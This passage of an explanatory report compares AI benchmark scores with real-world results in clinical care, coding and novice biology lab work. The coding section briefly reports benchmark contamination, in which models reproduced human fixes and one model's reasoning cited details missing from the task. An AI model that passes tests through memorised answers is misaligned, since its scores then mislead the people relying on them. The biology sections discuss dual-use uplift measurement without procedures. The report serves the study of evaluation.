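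An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3.0%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients are at the clinic where more treatments fail. The trial's statistical model accounts for this by giving each clinic and each officer a separate baseline. In the real data, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. However, each estimate was very uncertain, and the estimation method pulls the clinics' results towards one another, so this is weaker evidence than it appears.

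### Why the result is inconclusive

The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio of treatment failure is 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with the tool lowering the odds by as much as 45% or raising them by as much as 8%. The best estimate of the absolute effect is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

The trial was too small to settle whether AI assistance modestly reduces treatment failure, so the statement in the paper's abstract that it "did not reduce treatment failure" does not prove that the tool has no benefit. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. An effect that large is unlikely, because it falls just outside the interval. Even five fewer failures per 1,000 patients would be well worth having, since the model cost four US cents per patient to run.

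The evidence on safety is limited for the same reason. The reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool. Fourteen patients in the tool group and 17 in the control group died or went into hospital, but these numbers are too small to rule out rare harms. Detecting a modest difference in such events could take more than 100,000 patients.

The trial may also have understated the tool's effect. Penda already ran regular audits and gave its clinicians feedback, which left less room for improvement. Officers in the two groups worked in the same clinics and could learn from each other. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in almost the same clinics, so some officers in the control group had probably used AI Consult before. In the earlier study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts.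 If those clinicians had learned to avoid mistakes, any who were later in the control group could have kept that skill.

The process measures improved again. Reviewers of 2,000 visits rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of officers with the tool more highly than those of officers without it, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. However, officers could copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record, so a better plan there may partly be the model's own text.

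When the researchers checked specific decisions, the differences mostly disappeared. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a high temperature in the tool group and 79% in the control group. The researchers also found no clear difference in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition, although some of these comparisons involved few patients. Average spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, which is more than the model cost to run.

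### What clinicians did with the warnings

Good advice can improve care only if clinicians act on it. Before the Penda studies, much of the research on AI help for clinicians used written cases, including Goh and colleagues' 2024 randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning. Such studies can't show what clinicians do with a warning during a busy shift.

In the Kenyan trial, the panel of family doctors reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They rated about 92% as safe and appropriate (49.4% definitely and 42.4% mostly) and only 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate. Yet the officers followed the advice fully in just 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

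The reviewers considered 716 of the officers' decisions about the advice (71.6%) unjustified, but officers rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases. Even if the reviewers objected to every complete rejection and every case of full compliance, officers followed only part of the advice in at least 289 of the decisions the reviewers objected to.

Much of the loss therefore came after the model had given good advice, as it did for members of the public in the Oxford trial. But the reviewers had not met the patients, and an officer may have had reasons that were not in the record. One clinician in the earlier study complained that AI Consult flagged injections as a problem even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Others asked for advice that took account of the drugs available locally.

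Penda's experience in the earlier study suggests that uptake can improve. AI Consult also ran silently for clinicians without access to it, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so clinicians who saw the warnings were doing little about them. Penda then sped up the software, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. That share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

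The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the first month to 12.7% in the main period. Korom and colleagues attribute the increase to the campaign, but the margins of error overlap, and the faster software could also have helped. The later trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, so it measured AI Consult's effect under ordinary conditions.

During the first month of the earlier study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen levels died after several red alerts from AI Consult went unheeded. The alerts recommended giving oxygen and checking the child's breathing again. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because alerts did not yet appear reliably.

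### From a correct diagnosis to a recovered patient

Comparing MAI-DxO's 83% with the Kenyan trial's failure rates can't measure a generalisation gap, because both the systems and the measures differ. The comparison still helps identify what a simulation leaves out.

One difference is the patients. Medical journals publish cases because they are unusual or difficult, whereas about 60% of the patients in the Kenyan trial had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses pass without treatment. The trial also excluded people who needed emergency care. The failure rate was 2%, so by the trial's measure about 98% of patients were already doing well and no tool could improve their result.

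Suppose treatment fails for 20 out of 1,000 patients. Better decisions could have prevented 10 of those failures, and an AI tool warns about 8 of the 10. If clinicians act on half the warnings, the tool prevents 4 failures. If it warned about all 10 and clinicians still acted on half, it would prevent 5. If clinicians acted on every warning from the existing tool, it would prevent 8. In this hypothetical example, uptake limits the benefit more than the model's accuracy does.

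Clinics also have limited tests and treatments. In a simulation, the system can order a test and get the result, but Penda had to adjust AI Consult so that it would not recommend tests its clinics did not offer. Patients often did not receive even the care that was available. In the trial, officers with the tool classified 1,447 patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, but only 74 of those patients had a diabetes test. Of 132 patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure, 23 started treatment. The figures for the control group were similar, so the tool did not resolve these shortfalls in testing and treatment.

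### A chatbot that interviewed patients in Boston

AI can also help before the appointment. Google's AMIE is a chatbot that interviews patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. In earlier studies, actors played the patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy et al., 2026) tested it with 100 real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston, up to five days before their urgent care appointments.

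Eight weeks after the appointments, three doctors were able to determine the final diagnosis of 98 patients from their medical records. AMIE's lists of up to seven possible diagnoses had included the final one, or something very close to it, for 88 of these patients (90%). It was among the first three for 73 patients and at the top for 55 (56%). Such a list may help a doctor avoid overlooking something, but it is less useful to a patient without a doctor, who would have to choose from it.

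Clinic staff had already decided that none of the participants needed emergency care, so the study can't show whether AMIE would recognise an emergency, which was the central question in the ChatGPT Health dispute. The study also excluded pregnant patients and people seeking help for mental health problems, and participants needed good English and a computer, not just a phone. The 100 conversations correspond to about 7% of the clinic's urgent care visits in that period, and the participants tended to be younger than its other patients.

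A supervising doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it, for example if the advice might cause harm or the patient became distressed. None of the 100 conversations had to be stopped, but with a sample this small, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The supervisors also spoke to every patient afterwards and could correct mistakes. In one case, a supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The result supports further supervised use, but it doesn't establish that AMIE is safe without supervision.

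The study had no control group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved patients' care. The 90% figure may also be inflated, because the patients' doctors could read AMIE's suggestions before the appointment. In 57% of survey responses from doctors who had read them, the doctor said the conversation had probably or definitely changed what they did. No diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so AMIE's list could have influenced the diagnosis that the researchers later used to score it. Brodeur and colleagues found that accuracy was somewhat lower but still high for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

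Doctors who did not know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses about as highly as those of the patients' own doctors. They rated the human doctors' treatment plans as more practical and cost-effective. The comparison favoured the human doctors, who could examine the patients, read their medical records and see AMIE's interview.

Real patients also gave AMIE lower ratings than actors had in the earlier simulations, and fewer than half thought that it seemed honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential. Actors don't disclose their own medical history, so a simulation is a poor test of whether patients would trust AMIE with theirs.

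### When patients and clinicians rate the same conversation

A larger Google study suggests that patients' ratings are not a substitute for clinical review. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) analysed 866 conversations with 802 US adults who wanted to prepare for a medical appointment. They randomly assigned people to an ordinary chatbot or to one that followed set steps, such as explaining what to expect and drawing up questions for the clinician. Both chatbots used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

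The structured chatbot did better with both patients and clinicians. Among patients who answered a survey, 73.8% of those who used the structured chatbot felt prepared for their appointment, compared with 57.0% of those who used the ordinary one. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of completed conversations rated 67.2% of those with the structured chatbot as comprehensive at every step, compared with 50.6% of those with the ordinary one.

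But the researchers found no significant correlation between patients' and clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. The structured chatbot could raise both average ratings even if patients and clinicians preferred different conversations. A developer who relied only on patients' ratings could therefore miss clinical weaknesses, while clinicians' ratings alone might not show whether patients felt helped.

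Tan and colleagues go further and describe the two kinds of rating as independent, but their data don't quite establish this. They tested for at least a moderate correlation (above 0.3), so a weaker one may exist. Most ratings were also high, and with so little variation a correlation is harder to detect.

Neither kind of rating measures what happened at the appointment. Two weeks later, the researchers asked patients about it, but only 59 of those who replied had seen a clinician by then. Of these, 71.7% in the structured group and 69.2% in the control group had raised the topics they prepared. Only 13 of the 59 were in the control group, which is too few to tell whether people who felt better prepared had a more useful appointment.

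## Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Coding benchmarks grade AI models by running automated tests on their code, which is also how programmers check much of their own work. In a working project, a maintainer must also agree to add the code and then look after it. Researchers can show maintainers the same code that passed the tests, so this comparison between benchmark and real-world performance is cleaner than most of the medical ones.

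### How SWE-bench Verified works

SWE-bench Verified became a standard test of coding agents, which are models that read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Each task began as an issue, which is a problem reported on the code-sharing website GitHub. A programmer then wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code), and the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, merged it into the project.

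The agent receives the issue text and the code as it was just before the human fix, and writes its own patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the patch is graded with two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other passes on both the old code and the human fix, so it catches patches that break something else. The agent gets credit only if its patch passes every test.

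An agent could cheat by looking up the human fix. To prevent this, the research group Epoch AI cuts off internet access and deletes the project's later history in its own runs, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because many tasks in the original SWE-bench were vague or had unfair tests. Three software engineers checked each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. By mid-2026 the best scores were close to the maximum. A table from R&D World (2026) lists 88.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's score does not necessarily mean that it could handle 95% of such issues in a real project.

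### What maintainers thought of the patches

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a study checking this kind of conclusion. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI patches, 265 of which had passed the hidden tests. The patches covered 95 issues and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

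The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. METR asked them to review as they normally would, but to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. This exception made the review slightly more lenient toward the AI patches.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had really merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Code review is partly a matter of taste. On average, the maintainers judged the human patches to be about 90% of the way to something they would merge, so many of the rejected ones probably needed only small changes. METR used the 68% as the human standard:

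adjusted acceptance = raw acceptance ÷ 68%

If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%, meaning they accepted its patches half as often as human-written ones.

Acceptance was on average 34.9 percentage points below the automated score before this correction and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 57% of the issues, while maintainers would have accepted their patches on about 22%, or 33% after the correction. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, though the corrected averages put the share at just over 40%.

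The correction is uncertain because it depends on only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty. At 54%, the average gap would shrink to about 16 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the human acceptance rate and made the AI patches look worse by comparison.

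The maintainers rejected some patches over code quality, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others for the more serious reason that they broke other code or didn't fix the original problem, even though they had passed every test. Tests can miss such failures because they catch only the mistakes their authors thought to check for.

The reasons for rejecting patches also changed as the models improved. Maintainers accepted only a few more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of Opus 4's failures were only about code quality. Test scores appeared to rise 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but the evidence for this is weak. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

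METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. The 24 points therefore apply to first drafts. An agent that can fix its patch after one short comment is far more useful than one that needs a maintainer to rewrite it, but this study doesn't measure that difference.

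### Tests that reject correct code

Faulty tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, one issue was a request for the code-checking tool pylint to read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue didn't request. For example, one human patch to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, but the agent was given a description of only one and tested on all three.

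The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If they were impossible without inside knowledge, no model could honestly score above about 84%. Fable 5 scored 95.0%, so it failed about 25 tasks and must have passed at least 57 of the faulty ones. Some of these may be easier to solve than the reviewers thought, since a good programmer might guess a function's name from the surrounding code.

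The other explanation is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task. Each could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that wasn't in the issue and the software version that later introduced it. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

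METR's maintainers found much less evidence of unfair tests than OpenAI's reviewers did. They reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and would have accepted a patch for only one of those issues. With so small a sample, the true rate could be almost 20%. The two groups also checked different things. OpenAI's reviewers looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular rejected patch was good enough to merge.

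OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were again too strict, while others were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass, a problem human reviewers flagged in 9.4% of the tasks. Overly strict tests lower scores, lax tests and contamination raise them, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

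### Requests as people write them

Even with perfect tests, SWE-bench Verified would still differ from everyday programming because its issues are mostly long, careful reports, while someone using a coding agent may type only "this crashes on empty input, fix it".

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined the first request in 718 real sessions with coding agents and found that 88% gave just the problem, sometimes with minor extras such as a link. Only 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro were that sparse. To measure how much this difference matters, the researchers used a language model to split the issue text of 381 tasks into parts, such as the problem, the steps to reproduce it and the desired behaviour. They then removed the parts that users usually leave out and reworded the rest in a casual style, but kept the code and hidden tests the same.

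All seven models tested did worse with the short requests, by 6.4 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest score in both versions but fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. MiniMax M3 dropped the least, from 34.1% to 30.1%. Scores fell by an average of 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for new features. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second.

To find the cause, Kim and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time for four of the models. The casual wording made no consistent difference, and neither did leaving out the steps to reproduce a bug or details of the user's computer. But removing the description of what the program should do instead lowered success on bug fixes by a further 8.0 points.

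Part of this loss may come from the tests. If a program crashes on empty input, a programmer could make it return an empty result or show an error message. Either would satisfy the short request, but the hidden tests may accept only the one in the original fix. A real user might be happy with either, or could ask for the other. The agents in this experiment could neither ask questions first nor get a reply, so the 6.4-point loss may overstate what users lose in a longer exchange. The study also left out the strongest models of 2026, which may be better at working out what a user wants.

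### Whether AI makes developers faster

Coding agents can still be useful when few of their first drafts are accepted, because a developer can correct a flawed patch and still save time. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure how AI affects the time developers take. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, most of which they expected to take an hour or two. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

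Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, according to the abstract quoted on Simon Willison's weblog. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had. They overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points on average (METR, 2026), which implies they thought it had saved them about a fifth of their time. The best models of early 2025 could already solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, and few people who knew those scores would have predicted a slowdown.

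That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Trial | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

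METR considers the later estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who joined, 30–50% said they had withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Task times were also hard to measure because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

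Developers tended to keep tasks out of the trial if they expected AI to shorten them substantially. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 12% on the tasks of this kind that remained, compared with 6% across all the tasks in the trial. This supports the suspicion that the missing tasks lowered the measured speed-up.

METR then surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, asking about speed and value separately because AI can make it quick to build something hardly worth building, such as an interactive dashboard for a minor dataset. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the increase in value were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR has some doubts about even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported smaller gains than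 any other group. Respondents also put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although the first trial had measured a slowdown at about that time. The survey and the trial involved different people and different questions, so their results don't strictly conflict.

METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The speed estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

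This suggests that AI now speeds up at least some software and research work considerably. But the assessment measures progress largely by new models' scores on tasks with clear answers. If those scores overstate how useful the models are, useful ability may be growing more slowly than the doubled pace suggests.

### Grading code as a maintainer would

Having maintainers review every patch from every new model would be slow and expensive, so Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, asked them to write down their standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version of the resulting benchmark. More than 20 open-source developers built 150 tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

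FrontierCode still runs hidden tests, but a language model can adapt them to the names an agent has chosen, so that a correct solution doesn't fail the way the pylint ones did. Other checks test whether the patch changes only what it needs to and whether the agent's own tests fail on the old code, as they should if they detect the problem. A language model also reviews the code's quality. Some criteria are blocking, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed them. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and any other patch earns a weighted share of the points.

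One task asked for a single function to print all of a program's warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error output. The program's output is correct, so a test of it would pass. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of these longer warnings will go there. The maintainer had made printing all warnings through the function a blocking criterion.

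Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50, compared with 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified. This difference does not establish a generalisation gap, because the tasks are different and may be harder. METR's study is better evidence of a gap because maintainers and automated tests judged the same patches.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) draws on more projects than the previous version, 1.1, and sets 43% more blocking criteria. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, for example by checking whether an agent that fixes a bug also fixes the same bug elsewhere in the code. All the models scored lower than on version 1.1, but by very different amounts.

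| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Kimi K3 was about 10 points behind Opus 5.5 on the older version and almost 28 points behind on the new one. A buyer who saw only the older version's scores could easily have decided that the cheapest of the five models was good enough.

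Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). Anthropic's comparison lists GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. The gap between Fable and Carbon may partly reflect their effort settings, since Fable ran at a very high setting and Carbon at a medium one. But Fable scored lower at its maximum setting, where it cost an average of $44.70 per task, than at the setting just below.

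Fable's score of 49.1% is an average across its patches, not the share that maintainers would merge. Patches that fail a blocking criterion score zero and the others can lose points for minor faults, so at least 49.1% of patches must clear every blocking criterion. If the patches that clear them all earned 90% of the points on average, they would make up about 55% of the total.

It is also unclear how well a good human programmer would score. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the patch the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found overlooked problems in the merged code. Some of those human patches might fail FrontierCode's criteria, just as METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the merged patches they saw. Expressing Fable's 49.1% as a percentage of the human standard, as METR did, would require grading human patches by the same criteria.

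Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data, but this also makes the criteria hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" and *FrontierCode 1.1* "Not enough info".

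## Written biology tests and laboratory work by novices

An AI model that helps a student with an experiment could also help someone make a biological weapon, so developers test how well their models answer questions about laboratory work before releasing them. If these tests overstate a model's performance, they make it look more dangerous than it is, whereas a medical or coding benchmark with the same flaw makes a model look more useful than it is.

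The danger depends largely on uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with the internet alone. Most benchmarks don't measure uplift, because they test the model alone. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). In a laboratory trial that summer, some novices had access to o3 and other leading models, while others had only the internet. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many people completed a core set of tasks.

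### What a written virology test asks

The questions that o3 answered so well came from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a 2025 benchmark about laboratory methods and working out why experiments fail. It has 279 questions, 172 of which need an image. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer language model, virology experts developed and reviewed the questions, and the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

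Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and a correct answer must identify all the true ones. Random guessing on a five-statement question would succeed about once in 32 attempts. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues, but they averaged only 22.2%.

The Beam report describes VCT as a measure of practical virology knowledge, not of whether a model could help someone misuse biology from start to finish. A VCT question also contains an expert's description of the problem, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong and then describe it well enough to get useful advice.

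OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a benchmark that is closer to everyday laboratory work, which involves failed experiments and ambiguous images. Its 100 routine tasks are based on raw experimental data, but they still test a model without a person doing the laboratory work.

### Novices with AI on written tests

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI helped people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments answer written questions from eight sets of tasks. Participants could use either o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models, or only the internet.

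On VCT, novices averaged 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which was better than the experts did. Across all the tests, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The paper's abstract describes this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but overall accuracy rose by a factor of roughly 3.4, from about 5% to just over 17%.

The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. The Oxford trial of health chatbots also found that people using the models did worse than the models alone, but Zhang and colleagues' novices still did much better than the control group. However, only ten people answered the short written questions, so the result may not hold for other novices.

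AI gave no advantage on a long virology design task, where participants scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because all participants received the key research paper, but the explanation is uncertain because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If the explanation is right, AI helped on the other tests partly by finding information, and that help would matter less for laboratory techniques that are already well explained online.

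### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. Their research group, Active Site, recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the main techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks.

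The tasks represented stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used harmless materials and kept the stages separate. Participants received a goal for each task and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the results. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

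The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA) and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three. The table also includes two other tasks. Most of the task percentages are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
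|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring small volumes | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in cell culture came closest, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% with AI and 62.5% without). This subgroup result is weaker evidence than the main comparison because it leaves out people who stopped attending and was one of several comparisons.

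Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so a modest benefit is plausible but not established.

The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead tends to show up again at later steps. The 21 leads are therefore weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be.

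### Uplift on paper and at the bench

The two studies can be roughly compared by uplift, the factor by which AI raised novices' success, although VCT scores and laboratory completion rates are different measures. Both studies compared novices who had mid-2025 models with novices who had only the internet. AI multiplied success by about 3.4 on the written tests and by an estimated 1.42 on a typical laboratory task. The written-test figure is above the upper end of the uncertainty interval for the laboratory estimate.

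Part of the difference arises because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. In the internet group, 77.6% succeeded at measuring small volumes, so AI could have multiplied that rate by at most 1.29. But success rates in cloning, virus production and measuring RNA had plenty of room to rise, and the ratios for those tasks were only between 0.85 and 1.58. These ratios are uncertain, but they suggest that written tests overstated how much the models would help novices in a laboratory.

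### Bad plans and unskilled hands

A common explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because video can show a technique more directly than text. Yet more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. The trial measured whether the finished work met a standard, which depends on both skill and having the right plan.

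*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) separates planning from bench work for the cloning task. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join and how to join them. They could do this entirely at a computer, so it should have suited a language model.

In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct materials and only 12 had completed the task, which made bench work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces of DNA. Rodriguez and colleagues used participants' notebooks to work out what each person had used in their last attempt.

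| Stage of the cloning task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials but failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked. Among those with a workable plan, 12 of 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 12 of 56 (21%) in the original count. Some of the 31 might have failed in the laboratory anyway, and the people who chose the right plan may have been better at laboratory work. Still, the reanalysis shows that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle.

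The chat transcripts showed that the models often gave wrong advice, especially when participants wrote poor prompts. So the same models that did well on expert-written questions made mistakes when novices asked for help with a specific task. An expert might have noticed the mistakes, but a novice has little to check the advice against.

Hong and colleagues found that about 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. People who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Everyone had taken the same four-hour course on using language models, so the trial can't show whether better training would have helped. Hong and colleagues did not report how often participants ignored good advice, which was a large source of loss in the Kenyan clinics.

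Time was probably another obstacle. Half of the AI group had completed the cell culture task after about 31 days, and half of the internet group after about 45. Participants had to complete this task before attempting virus production, so many had little of the eight weeks left for it. The trial can't show how many people would have finished with another month.

### What the trial leaves open

The trial does not rule out a real effect on the core set, since the interval in the table runs from a three-quarters cut in the completion rate with AI to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They estimate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

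The result still surprised experts and skilled forecasters, who had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and one another's forecasts. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high.

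The models are now well over a year old, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the people with bad plans were as capable in the lab as the others. It suggests that better advice could have made a large difference to this task, although people would still have had to complete the other two tasks.

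The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the stages into one project. But they could not ask another person for help or work outside the sessions, and someone making a real attempt could do both.

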